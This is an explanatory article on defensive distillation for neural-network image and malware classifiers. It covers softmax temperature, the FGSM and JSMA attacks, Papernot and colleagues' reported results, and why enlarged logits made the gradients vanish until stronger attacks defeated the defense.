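# Defensive distillation and how stronger attacks defeated it

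## Adversarial examples, logits and softmax temperature

Defensive distillation trains a neural-network classifier so that small, deliberate changes to its input will not make it give a wrong answer. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method, which briefly looked like one of the few defenses that worked. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced attacks that got past it on every image tried. Both the defense and its failure depend on the softmax temperature, a number used in the network's last arithmetic step.

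### From logits to a decision

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and picks one class from a fixed list. The image is represented as a list of numbers x, one per pixel, usually between 0 and 1. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, until the network produces one score per class. These scores, written Z(x), are called logits and can be any real number.

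The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum, which makes the total 1. With the temperature T included, the probability of class i is

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}$$

Ordinary networks use T = 1, so dividing by T has no effect. The network chooses the class with the largest probability (the "argmax"). Exponentiation preserves order, so this is also the class with the largest logit, and the decision doesn't require the softmax.

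Training does need it. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\sum_i Y_i \log F_i(x)$$

where Y is the label. A normal label is "one-hot": 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the sum shrinks to minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.844 there costs 0.17, and a probability of 0.114 costs 2.17. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The list of those rates of change is the gradient, and training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, over and over. Nothing in the formula requires Y to be one-hot. It accepts any list of probabilities, and distillation relies on that.

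### What the temperature changes

Take a classifier with three classes, and an image for which the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse.

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| T = 10 | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.289 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | about 10⁻¹³ |

The answer is "cat" in every row, with dog second and horse third. What changes is how far apart they stand. Dividing one softmax output by another shows why:

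$$\frac{F_i}{F_j} = e^{(Z_i - Z_j)/T}$$

The ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, which softmax divides by the temperature T before exponentiating. If the logit for cat is 2 higher than the logit for dog, cat is about 7 times as probable as dog at T = 1, about 1.2 times at T = 10, and about 485 million times at T = 0.1. The probability of the top class approaches 1 as T approaches zero, and all N classes approach a probability of 1/N as T approaches infinity.

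In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in general that raising the temperature increases the entropy of a classifier's output (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are), unless the probabilities are already equal. They also prove that changing the temperature never changes the hard prediction, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this guarantee. Changing the temperature of a trained network therefore cannot correct any of its mistakes, including those provoked by an attacker. Temperature can make a network more robust only by changing what the network learns.

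Softmax depends only on the quotient Z/T, so a network with logits of 40, 20 and 10 at T = 1 produces exactly the bottom row of the table. Nobody can tell from the probabilities alone whether the temperature is low or the logits are large.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. They made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel.

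The digits experiment in the same paper shows that these errors depend much more on the direction of the change than on its size, so general sensitivity to noise doesn't explain them. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified.

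Those handwritten digits come from MNIST, a dataset of 28×28-pixel greyscale images, 60,000 of which are for training. The other dataset used repeatedly in work on defensive distillation is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cars and cats.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must make it give a particular one, such as labeling a 7 as a 2. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difficulty depends on the target, since a 7 is closer to a 1 than to an 8. Carlini and Wagner therefore report targeted results for a randomly chosen target, for the easiest wrong class for each image, and for the hardest.

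Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "white-box" for an attack with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture, and "black-box" for one with little or no knowledge, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Sources disagree on what to call some attacks in between. NIST uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights, while *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) calls the same attacker black-box.

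Researchers assume white-box access, though it seems a lot to grant an attacker, because adversarial examples made on one network often work on another. Szegedy and colleagues crafted adversarial digits against one small network and fed them to a smaller one trained separately, which got 20.3% of them wrong. Gaussian noise of a larger size caused it no errors. A 20.3% success rate is far from reliable, and the rates for some of their other pairs of networks were much lower. Still, an attacker who can't see inside the target can train a substitute, attack that with full access, and use the resulting examples on the target.

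### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly altered" needs a number attached, or an attacker could just replace the picture. Nearly everyone uses one of three distances between the original image and the altered one:

- **L0** counts the pixels that changed, however much each one changed.
- **L2** is ordinary Euclidean distance: square the change to each pixel, add the squares up, take the root.
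- **L∞** ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel.

L0, L2 and L∞ can give very different measures of how much an image has changed. Turning four pixels of an MNIST digit from black to white gives an L0 of 4, an L2 of 2 and an L∞ of 1, which is the maximum L∞. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels gives an L0 of 784, which is the maximum L0, but an L2 of 2.8 and an L∞ of only 0.1. The first change looks like a few specks and the second like a faint haze. A network that resists the first kind of change may do poorly against the second, so a claim of robustness means little without a specified distance. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three distances matches human perception perfectly, and they use all three because earlier work did.

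### Why attacks follow gradients

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the noise experiment shows that changing them at random achieves little. An attacker can do much better with backpropagation. In training, backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight. The same backward pass can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel, so the attacker keeps the weights fixed and updates the image.

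Papernot and colleagues describe the attacks of the time as a two-step loop that estimates how sensitive the network is to each input number and then uses the estimate to choose a change. The estimate is a gradient, which an attacker can compute equally well from the loss, one of the softmax outputs, or one of the logits.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1. Shifting each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that reduces the gap lowers it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. If the directions are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the gap typically moves by only 0.28. In the example above, cat led dog by 2, so the first change is almost four times what is needed to erase that lead,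 while the random one would barely affect it. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to it over short distances, partly because engineers design them that way to make them easy to train.

Their attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method or FGSM, is this idea in one line:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here J is the training loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative changes by exactly ε, which is the L∞ distance between the original and altered images. Adding this step moves the image towards a larger loss on the correct class. A targeted version replaces y with the attacker's chosen class and subtracts the step, which moves the image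 towards that class.

The fast gradient sign method is very effective for a single-step attack. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A stronger maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. An ε of 0.25 is a large change, a quarter of the full range from black to white applied across the whole image, but MNIST digits stay legible because the original images are nearly pure black and white.

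Other attacks use more computation to find smaller changes. Szegedy and colleagues had used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine, to look for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which keeps the L0 change small by altering only the most influential pixels. On MNIST, it reached a chosen digit 97% of the time while changing 4.02% of the pixels on average. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an untargeted L2 attack of the same name, which approximates the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the predicted label changes.

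How robust a network appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM needed changes about five times as large as DeepFool did to fool one MNIST network, and that on some datasets FGSM never reaches a 100% success rate, however large ε gets. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance, but a failed attack proves very little, so a network that resists FGSM may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

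### Distillation before it was a defense

Distillation began as a way to make neural networks smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted the accuracy of a very large network, or of the combined predictions of several networks, without the computation needed to run them for every user. Their method trains a small network to imitate the large one. The large network is called the teacher, and the small one, which is deployed, is called the distilled network.

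The distilled network learns from the teacher's full probability vectors, called soft labels, instead of one-hot labels. A one-hot label records only that an image shows a 2, while the teacher's probabilities also record that this 2 looks a bit like a 3 and hardly at all like a 7. But a good teacher assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so this extra information is contained in very small numbers. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a 2 with a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Numbers that small have almost no influence on the cross-entropy loss.

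Raising the temperature makes the small probabilities visible again. At T = 20, and counting only those three classes, the same teacher's output becomes roughly 0.54 for the 2, 0.27 for the 3 and 0.19 for the 7. Distillation trains the teacher, runs it at a high temperature over a set of images, and stores its outputs as soft labels. It then trains the small network on those labels, with that network's softmax at the same high temperature. After training, the small network's temperature is set back to 1 for normal use.

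The mathematics shows what the small network is really copying. For one training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to its i-th logit is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,(q_i - p_i)$$

where q is the small network's softmax output and p the teacher's, both at temperature T. When T is large compared with the logits, and the logits of each network average zero, this comes to approximately

$$\frac{1}{N T^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

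with z for the small network's logits and v for the teacher's. Training at a high temperature thus amounts to pulling one set of logits towards the other. At lower temperatures the very negative logits count for less, which can help, because ordinary training hardly constrains them and they may be mostly noise.

On MNIST, a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained normally and without regularization, but only 74 when trained to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

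In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The distilled network's only information about 3s came from the small probabilities that the teacher had assigned to "3" for images of other digits. After they raised one bias term, the one for 3s, which was far too low, the network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

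## The 2016 proposal and its reported results

Hinton and colleagues distilled large networks into small ones to save computation. Papernot and colleagues (Patrick McDaniel, Xi Wu, Somesh Jha and Ananthram Swami) instead distilled a network into a new one with the same architecture, hoping that the new one would be harder to fool. They posted the paper in November 2015 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2016.

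### The training procedure

They wanted a defense that would leave the architecture alone, keep accuracy on ordinary images, add no delay when the network is in use, and work against altered images fairly close to the training data. These requirements ruled out most of what people had tried. Penalties on large weights cost accuracy, for example, and special activation functions made networks harder to train. Defensive distillation changes only the training, in four steps:

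1. Pick a temperature T well above 1, such as 20. Train the teacher on the images and their one-hot labels in the usual way, except that its softmax divides the logits by T.
2. Run the teacher over the same training images, still at temperature T, and store the probability vectors it produces. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network, with the same architecture, on the same images and the soft labels. Its softmax also runs at temperature T.
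4. Discard the teacher, set the second network's temperature to 1, and deploy it.

Defensive distillation mainly adds computation during training, because it requires two networks instead of one. At test time, the distilled network uses the same amount of computation as an ordinary one. Returning the temperature to T = 1 in the last step sharpens the output probabilities without changing the predicted class.

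### Why soft labels might help

With a one-hot label, the cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the network assigns the correct class a probability of 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards complete certainty on every image, even ambiguous ones. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a 7 written so badly that it looks like a 1. A network that assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, while one that assigns it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, so training favours the overconfident answer.

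Now suppose the teacher gave this image 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", and the second network trains on those numbers. Its loss is 1.85 if it answers 0.99 and 0.01, but only 0.67 if it answers 0.6 and 0.4, so training now penalizes overconfidence. The label also records that 7s and 1s have similar shapes. Papernot and colleagues argue that a network trained this way fits less tightly to individual images, so a small change to an image should produce only a small change in the output.

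The same mathematics contains a difficulty, which they point out themselves. Cross-entropy with soft labels splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i F_i(x) \log F^d_i(x) = H\big(F(x)\big) + KL\big(F(x)\,\|\,F^d(x)\big)$$

F is the teacher's output and Fᵈ is the distilled network's. H is the entropy of the soft label, which training the distilled network doesn't change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the distilled network reproduces the teacher exactly, so perfect training would also reproduce all of the teacher's adversarial examples.

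Papernot and colleagues reply that real training is imperfect. It uses a finite number of images and only approximates the solution of a hard optimization problem, and in their experiments the second network did behave better under attack than the first. The observation is reasonable, but it means the defense depends on imperfections in training, and the argument doesn't show why those imperfections should help. They also cite the universality theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, to establish that a network resistant to adversarial changes exists, but the theorem gives no reason to expect distillation to find it.

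### The Jacobian argument

A more specific argument concerns the gradients that attackers use. The Jacobian of a network is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input number, so for an MNIST network it has 10 × 784 entries. Large entries mean that a small change to a pixel moves the probabilities a lot. Papernot and colleagues differentiate the softmax at temperature T, and their result can be rearranged as

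$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,F_i\left(\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial Z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

This formula depends on the temperature T through both the factor of 1/T in front and the probabilities F.

The earlier image has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. Suppose brightening one pixel lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit, each by 1 per unit of brightness, and leaves the horse logit unchanged. The derivative of the cat probability with respect to that pixel is then −0.228 at T = 1 and −0.036 at T = 10, about six times smaller. Papernot and colleagues conclude that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the model less sensitive to its input.

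However, the deployed network runs at T = 1, which removes the factor of 1/T. They argue that the lower sensitivity survives because it is "encoded in the weights during training", and changing the temperature afterward doesn't change the weights. They describe this as an intuition that matches their experiments and say it needs further formal analysis. The weak point is the phrase "for fixed logits", because Carlini and Wagner (2016) later found, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, that a network trained at temperature T learns logits about T times larger.

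### The stability argument

The last piece of theory comes from work by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues on when a learning method generalises, meaning that it does about as well on new data as the best available model would. Their theorem needs two properties. The method must come close to the lowest possible loss on its training set as the set grows. It must also be stable: if S and S′ are two training sets of n items that differ in a single item, and A(S) and A(S′) are the models trained on them, then for every possible test item z,

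$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)| \le \varepsilon(n)$$

where ℓ is the loss and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. In words, replacing one training image should hardly matter to the result. A method with both properties generalises, whatever distribution the data come from.

Papernot and colleagues argue that distillation has both properties. At a suitable temperature, they say, teachers trained on S and S′ will produce nearly the same soft labels, which they take to satisfy the stability condition, and the second round of training minimises the loss on those labels. They write that they "did not strictly prove" better generalisation and that such proofs are difficult for neural networks, where the optimisation problem is non-convex and training may stop at a poor solution. They present the analysis as an initial step for others to build on.

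Even as an intuition, the argument has gaps. The definition of stability concerns the loss of the finished model, while the argument covers only the labels. At a very high temperature, all soft labels approach 1/N for every class, so any two teachers will agree closely, whatever they have learned. More importantly, generalisation in this sense is about new inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs that way. Papernot and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that adversarial examples need not come from the distribution the network is trained to model. Ordinary generalisation did little to protect their undefended MNIST network, which classified 99.51% of the test digits correctly, since the attack they used on it succeeded 95.89% of the time.

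The theory gave some reasons to try defensive distillation but did not guarantee that it would work, so the case for it depended on the experiments.

### How they tested it

Papernot and colleagues used one type of nine-layer network for MNIST and another, with more units in each layer, for CIFAR-10. Both had four convolutional layers (which scan the image for local patterns), two pooling layers (which shrink the result), two fully connected layers, and a softmax layer. They trained both for 50 passes through the data. Without distillation, the CIFAR-10 network reached 80.95% accuracy, which they considered comparable to the best results at the time for training without adding altered copies of the training images.

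The attack was JSMA, which changes few pixels and changes them completely. To turn an image into a chosen target class t, it considers every pair of pixels (p, q) and computes two sums of derivatives:

$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

α estimates how much brightening the pair would raise the target class, and β how much it would raise all the other classes together. JSMA discards any pair unless α is positive and β is negative, and picks the remaining pair with the largest value of −α × β. It sets both pixels to full white, removes them from the search, recomputes the derivatives, and starts again.

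Papernot and colleagues, who introduced JSMA in an earlier paper, search over pairs of pixels because very few single pixels pass both tests. In their example, one pixel has a target derivative (α) of 5 and a sum for the other classes (β) of 0.1, so it fails the test on β. Another has α = −0.5 and β = −6, so it fails the test on α. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair easily passes both tests.

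The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking pair at each step and never undoes a choice. In this form, it only brightens pixels.

In the evaluation of defensive distillation, JSMA stopped when the network output the target class, which counted as a success, or when it had changed more than 112 features, which counted as a failure. A feature is one input number. For MNIST, that is one pixel, so 112 features are 14.29% of the image's 784 pixels. The threshold came from a study of human perception in the JSMA paper. The researchers showed 1,707 altered digits to 184 people online. When no more than 14.29% of the pixels had been changed, people recognised 95% of the images as digits and named 90% of them correctly, compared with 97.4% and 95.3% for unaltered digits. Above the threshold, they named only 71% correctly.

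Papernot and colleagues kept the limit of 112 features for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so 112 is a much smaller fraction of the image, about 3.6%. The human study had covered only digits.

The JSMA paper computed its derivatives from the last layer before the softmax, because the softmax produced extreme derivative values that weakened the attack. However, the authors told Carlini and Wagner in personal communication that they had used the softmax outputs for the distilled networks.

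For each dataset, Papernot and his colleagues chose 100 test images at random and attacked each one nine times, once for every wrong class, for a total of 900 attempts per network. They repeated this for networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100.

### Attack success at each temperature

The table gives the percentage of the 900 attempts in which JSMA reached its target.

| Distillation temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
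|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

Defensive distillation reduced JSMA's successes on MNIST from nearly every attempt to 4 out of 900, and on CIFAR-10 from 791 to 46. The small variations at the bottom of the MNIST column are probably noise, since the difference between 0.45% and 1.45% is nine attempts.

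Some of these figures vary within the paper. For CIFAR-10, the text gives 89.9% without distillation and 16.76% at T = 20, but the table gives 87.89% and 18.23%. The conclusion puts the final CIFAR-10 rate below 5%, but the table gives 5.11%. The discrepancies are too small to affect the overall result.

As the top rows show, distillation at T = 1 made almost no difference on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack did slightly better against the distilled network than against the ordinary one. Training on a teacher's probabilities therefore gave no protection by itself, but protection appeared as the temperature increased.

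Papernot and colleagues noticed that the success rate levels off at high temperatures, and they attributed this to how flat the soft labels had become. The largest probability in the CIFAR-10 network's output averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. With ten classes it can't go below 0.1, so raising the temperature beyond T = 40 hardly changes the labels. The strongest protection therefore came from nearly uniform labels, in which the similarities between classes appear only as small differences around 0.1.

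### Accuracy

Distillation barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, which was a large part of the method's appeal. The MNIST network distilled at T = 20 classified 99.05% of the test set correctly, against 99.51% without distillation, and accuracy fell by less than 1.28 percentage points at every temperature. The CIFAR-10 network improved from 80.95% to 81.39% at T = 20, and its largest drop at any temperature was 1.37 points.

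Papernot and colleagues suggest that defenders try several temperatures and choose one that balances accuracy against robustness. For their MNIST network they recommend T = 20, where JSMA succeeded 1.34% of the time.

### Gradients and confidence

To check that distillation made the network less sensitive to its input, Papernot and colleagues computed the average size of the gradients for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and sorted the images by that size.

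| Mean gradient size | No distillation | Distilled at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 0.001 | 4,763 images | 172 images |
| Smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8 images | 7,908 images |

Papernot et al. reported that defensive distillation reduced the network's gradients by factors of more than 10³⁰, and took this as evidence that the distilled network is smoother around the test images. They also found that the gradients grew again when a network was trained for too long, and recommended stopping training early.

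A 10³⁰-fold drop in gradients is hard to reconcile with the theory behind defensive distillation. The Jacobian argument predicts that derivatives shrink by roughly a factor of the temperature, or a modest multiple of it, which is far less than 10³⁰ at a temperature of 100. The computations also used 32-bit arithmetic, in which a number below 10⁻⁴⁰ is barely distinguishable from zero. Moreover, a gradient near zero describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, and the output can be flat there but still drop sharply a short distance away.

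The confidence figures are odd as well. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Papernot and colleagues recorded the probability of the predicted class if the prediction was right, and 0 if it was wrong, and then averaged over the test set. The average rose steadily with temperature:

| Distillation temperature | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 71.85% | 71.99% | 78.05% | 80.77% | 81.06% |

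The network distilled at T = 20 classified 81.39% of images correctly, so its average confidence of 81.06% over all images implies about 99.6% on the images it got right. The same calculation for T = 1 gives roughly 89%. Soft labels were supposed to discourage overconfidence, and they may have done so at the training temperature, but once the temperature went back to 1, the network was almost completely certain of nearly every correct answer. The MNIST results were inconclusive because confidence there was already near 99%. Papernot and colleagues regarded the increase in confidence as a benefit and expected it to "lead to strictly better models".

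### The minimum-change measure

Success rates depend on where the attack has to stop, and 112 features is a somewhat arbitrary limit. Papernot and colleagues therefore also defined robustness as a distance. For an image x, let Δ(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the network give a different class:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{\delta}\,\{\|\delta\| : \text{class}(x+\delta) \ne \text{class}(x)\}$$

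The network's robustness is the average of Δ(x) over the images it is likely to receive. If the average is large, an attacker typically has to change an image a lot.

Nobody could compute this measure for these networks, since that would mean checking every possible change to every image, so Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to approximate it. They attacked all 10,000 test images, took the easiest of the nine targets for each, and averaged the share of features JSMA changed. For MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20, or from about 12 pixels to about 108, which they report as an increase of 790%. (Their summary of results gives 14.08% instead of 13.79%.) For CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50, or from about 12 features to about 79.

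These figures count the features that JSMA changed, and the true minimum may be much lower. If JSMA fools a network by changing 108 pixels, a better choice of 10 pixels might also have worked. Distances found by a particular attack are upper bounds on the true minimum, as *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes in its survey of such measures, and averaging them still gives only an upper bound. Carlini and Wagner add that the bound may be useless if the attack is weak and often fails.

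An increase from 12 pixels to 108 could therefore mean that the nearest adversarial examples moved further away, or that they stayed where they were and JSMA got worse at finding them. The comparison measures robustness only if JSMA works about equally well on both networks. There was no particular reason to assume that, since JSMA chooses pixels using derivatives, which distillation had reduced by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

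The limit of 112 features creates another problem. At T = 20, only 12 of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded, so at least 88 of the 100 images in that experiment survived all nine attacks. These images have no smallest successful change to include in the average. The paper doesn't specify what value was used instead, or whether the attack was allowed to run past the limit. If each failure counted as 112 pixels, the average would be close to 112 whenever JSMA mostly failed, which could explain the average of 108.

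### The smoothed-label control

Softening the labels by hand is a simpler way to keep a network from being too certain, and it needs no teacher. Papernot and colleagues tried this with their MNIST network, using 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the nine wrong ones. These labels, usually called smoothed labels, discourage certainty as the teacher's labels do, but they treat all wrong classes alike. The label for a sloppy 7 gives 1 and 8 the same value, even if the digit looks more like a 1.

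The same attack, JSMA, succeeded 86.00% of the time against the network with smoothed labels, compared with 95.89% against an ordinary network and a far lower rate against the distilled one. Papernot and colleagues attribute the distilled network's advantage to the teacher's labels, which contain information about similarities between classes that the smoothed labels lack.

The experiment doesn't quite support such a specific conclusion. The distilled network differs from the smoothed-label network in its labels, but it also trains at a high temperature, and the paper mentions no raised temperature for the smoothed-label network. The success rates at T = 1 suggest that temperature explains the difference. A network distilled at T = 1 still learns from a teacher's labels, which include class similarities, yet JSMA beat it 91% of the time on MNIST, so it did slightly worse than the smoothed-label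 network. One could defend the original reading by arguing that at T = 1 the similarities are contained in numbers too small to affect training, which is why Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature.

Papernot and colleagues do not report two other controls that would have helped to separate these explanations. One is a network trained on smoothed labels at a temperature (T) of 100 and deployed at T = 1. The other is the teacher, which was also trained at the high temperature, but on one-hot labels. Attacking it at T = 1 would have shown how much of the protection was due to distillation.

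Papernot and colleagues discuss a result that seemed to conflict with theirs. David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow, who had seen an early version of the paper, found that smoothed labels gave partial protection against FGSM. Papernot and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be enough to stop a one-step attack but not an iterative one such as JSMA. However, *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) reports that smoothing generally improves robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, against iterative attacks such as DeepFool as well as FGSM. This is the same kind of evidence that defensive distillation had in 2016, and it doesn't show that a defence will withstand attacks that weren't tested.

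### The claim that there would be no arms race

Defenses in computer security tend to provoke new attacks designed to get around them, but Papernot and colleagues argued that defensive distillation would not. They wrote that existing attacks "are designed to be approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model", and that even an attacker who knew about the defense would have no clear way to exploit that knowledge.

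The first half of this is doubtful for JSMA, the attack they used. JSMA makes a series of greedy choices and never revises them, and Carlini and Wagner point out that it "makes no claims of optimality". The second half amounts to saying that the proposal's authors couldn't think of a way to adapt an attack, and their paper describes no attempt to do so.

Papernot et al. listed some of what they had not tested. They had measured only the number of changed features and recommended that others try different distances. They thought the defense might still be vulnerable to L-BFGS, FGSM or attacks based on genetic algorithms, though they expected it to help there too. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) later reported that it did help against FGSM. Papernot et al. also noted that the method applies only to models with a softmax or something similar, because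 other models have no temperature to raise.

The paper also never tests whether the adversarial examples that fooled the undistilled network 95.89% of the time would fool the distilled one. This omission is harder to explain, because the paper justifies giving the attacker full access to the network on the grounds that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Every experiment crafts the adversarial examples directly on the network under test.

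### Distillation on malware

The first test outside image recognition was much less encouraging. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) applied distillation to networks that detect malicious Android apps. Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped propose the defense, co-wrote the paper, so it was not an attempt to discredit the method.

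Grosse and colleagues used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. DREBIN describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for camera access. An attacker wants malware to pass as harmless without breaking it, so the researchers allowed their attack, an adapted version of JSMA, only to add features. It could add at most 20, and only features that require an extra line in the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions.

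Even under these restrictions, the attack fooled ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on 63% to 69% of the malware they had previously caught. The rate depended on the share of malware in each training batch, which the researchers set at 30%, 40% or 50%. After distillation the rate fell to about 40%, with a low of 38.5% for the networks trained on 40% malware. When the attack worked, it needed about as many added features as before, roughly 14 to 16.

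Distillation also lowered the detectors' overall accuracy from about 96–98% to 93–95% and sharply raised the share of malware they missed without any attack. The 40% figure doesn't include this missed malware, which needs no adversarial changes to evade detection, because Grosse and colleagues count only malware that the network detected before the attack.

Distillation worked better than the alternatives in the same paper. Reducing the number of features generally made the networks easier to fool, and retraining on adversarial examples lowered the attack's success rate by at most six percentage points. But the distilled detector still let through about 40% of the malware it would otherwise have caught, which makes distillation a weak defense here and a much less effective one than in the image results.

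Grosse and colleagues didn't know the reason for the difference, but they suggested that the data might be responsible, since the features are binary, most of them are absent from any given app, and harmless apps vastly outnumber malicious ones. The number of classes may matter too. A malware detector has only two, so a soft label contains a single free number, the probability that the app is malicious. It can't show that an input resembles one wrong class more than another, the information that was supposed to make distillation work on digits.

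A later attempt had even less success. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested distillation at T = 10 because too high a temperature hurt the model's performance. Accuracy fell from 93% to 91.6%, and the distilled network was no more robust than the undefended one.

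## Why large logits made the gradients vanish

Defensive distillation shrank the CIFAR-10 network's gradients by factors of more than 10³⁰, although the theory behind it predicted a factor near the temperature. The gradients shrank this much because training at a high temperature makes the logits very large. The deployed network doesn't divide them by that temperature before applying the softmax, so the softmax's derivatives become too small for the computer to store.

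### How training at T enlarges the logits

The training loss depends on the logits Z only through the quotient Z/T. If an ordinary network does well on an image with logits of 4, 2 and 1, a network training at T = 100 gets the same loss from logits of 400, 200 and 100. It can easily produce these larger logits because its last layer before the softmax only multiplies and adds, so making that layer's weights and biases 100 times larger does the same to the logits. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the logits towards T times their ordinary size. At deployment the temperature drops to 1 but the weights stay the same, so the softmax receives 400, 200 and 100.

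Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by measuring the L1 norm of each image's ten logits, which is the sum of their absolute values. It averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network (standard deviation 6.4) and 482 for a network distilled at T = 100 (standard deviation 457). This increase is 83-fold, slightly less than 100-fold. Training may have stopped before the logits finished growing, since at temperature T they must grow T times as large, and the gradient that moves them includes a factor of 1/T.

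The large standard deviations mean that the logits vary a lot between images. Even after distillation, some images probably still have fairly small logits and therefore usable gradients. This fits the CIFAR-10 measurements, where a small minority of images still had gradients of ordinary size.

Larger logits also explain why distillation made the network more confident. Carlini and Wagner describe the deployed network in a ten-class problem as giving each wrong class a tiny probability ε and the predicted class 1 − 9ε.

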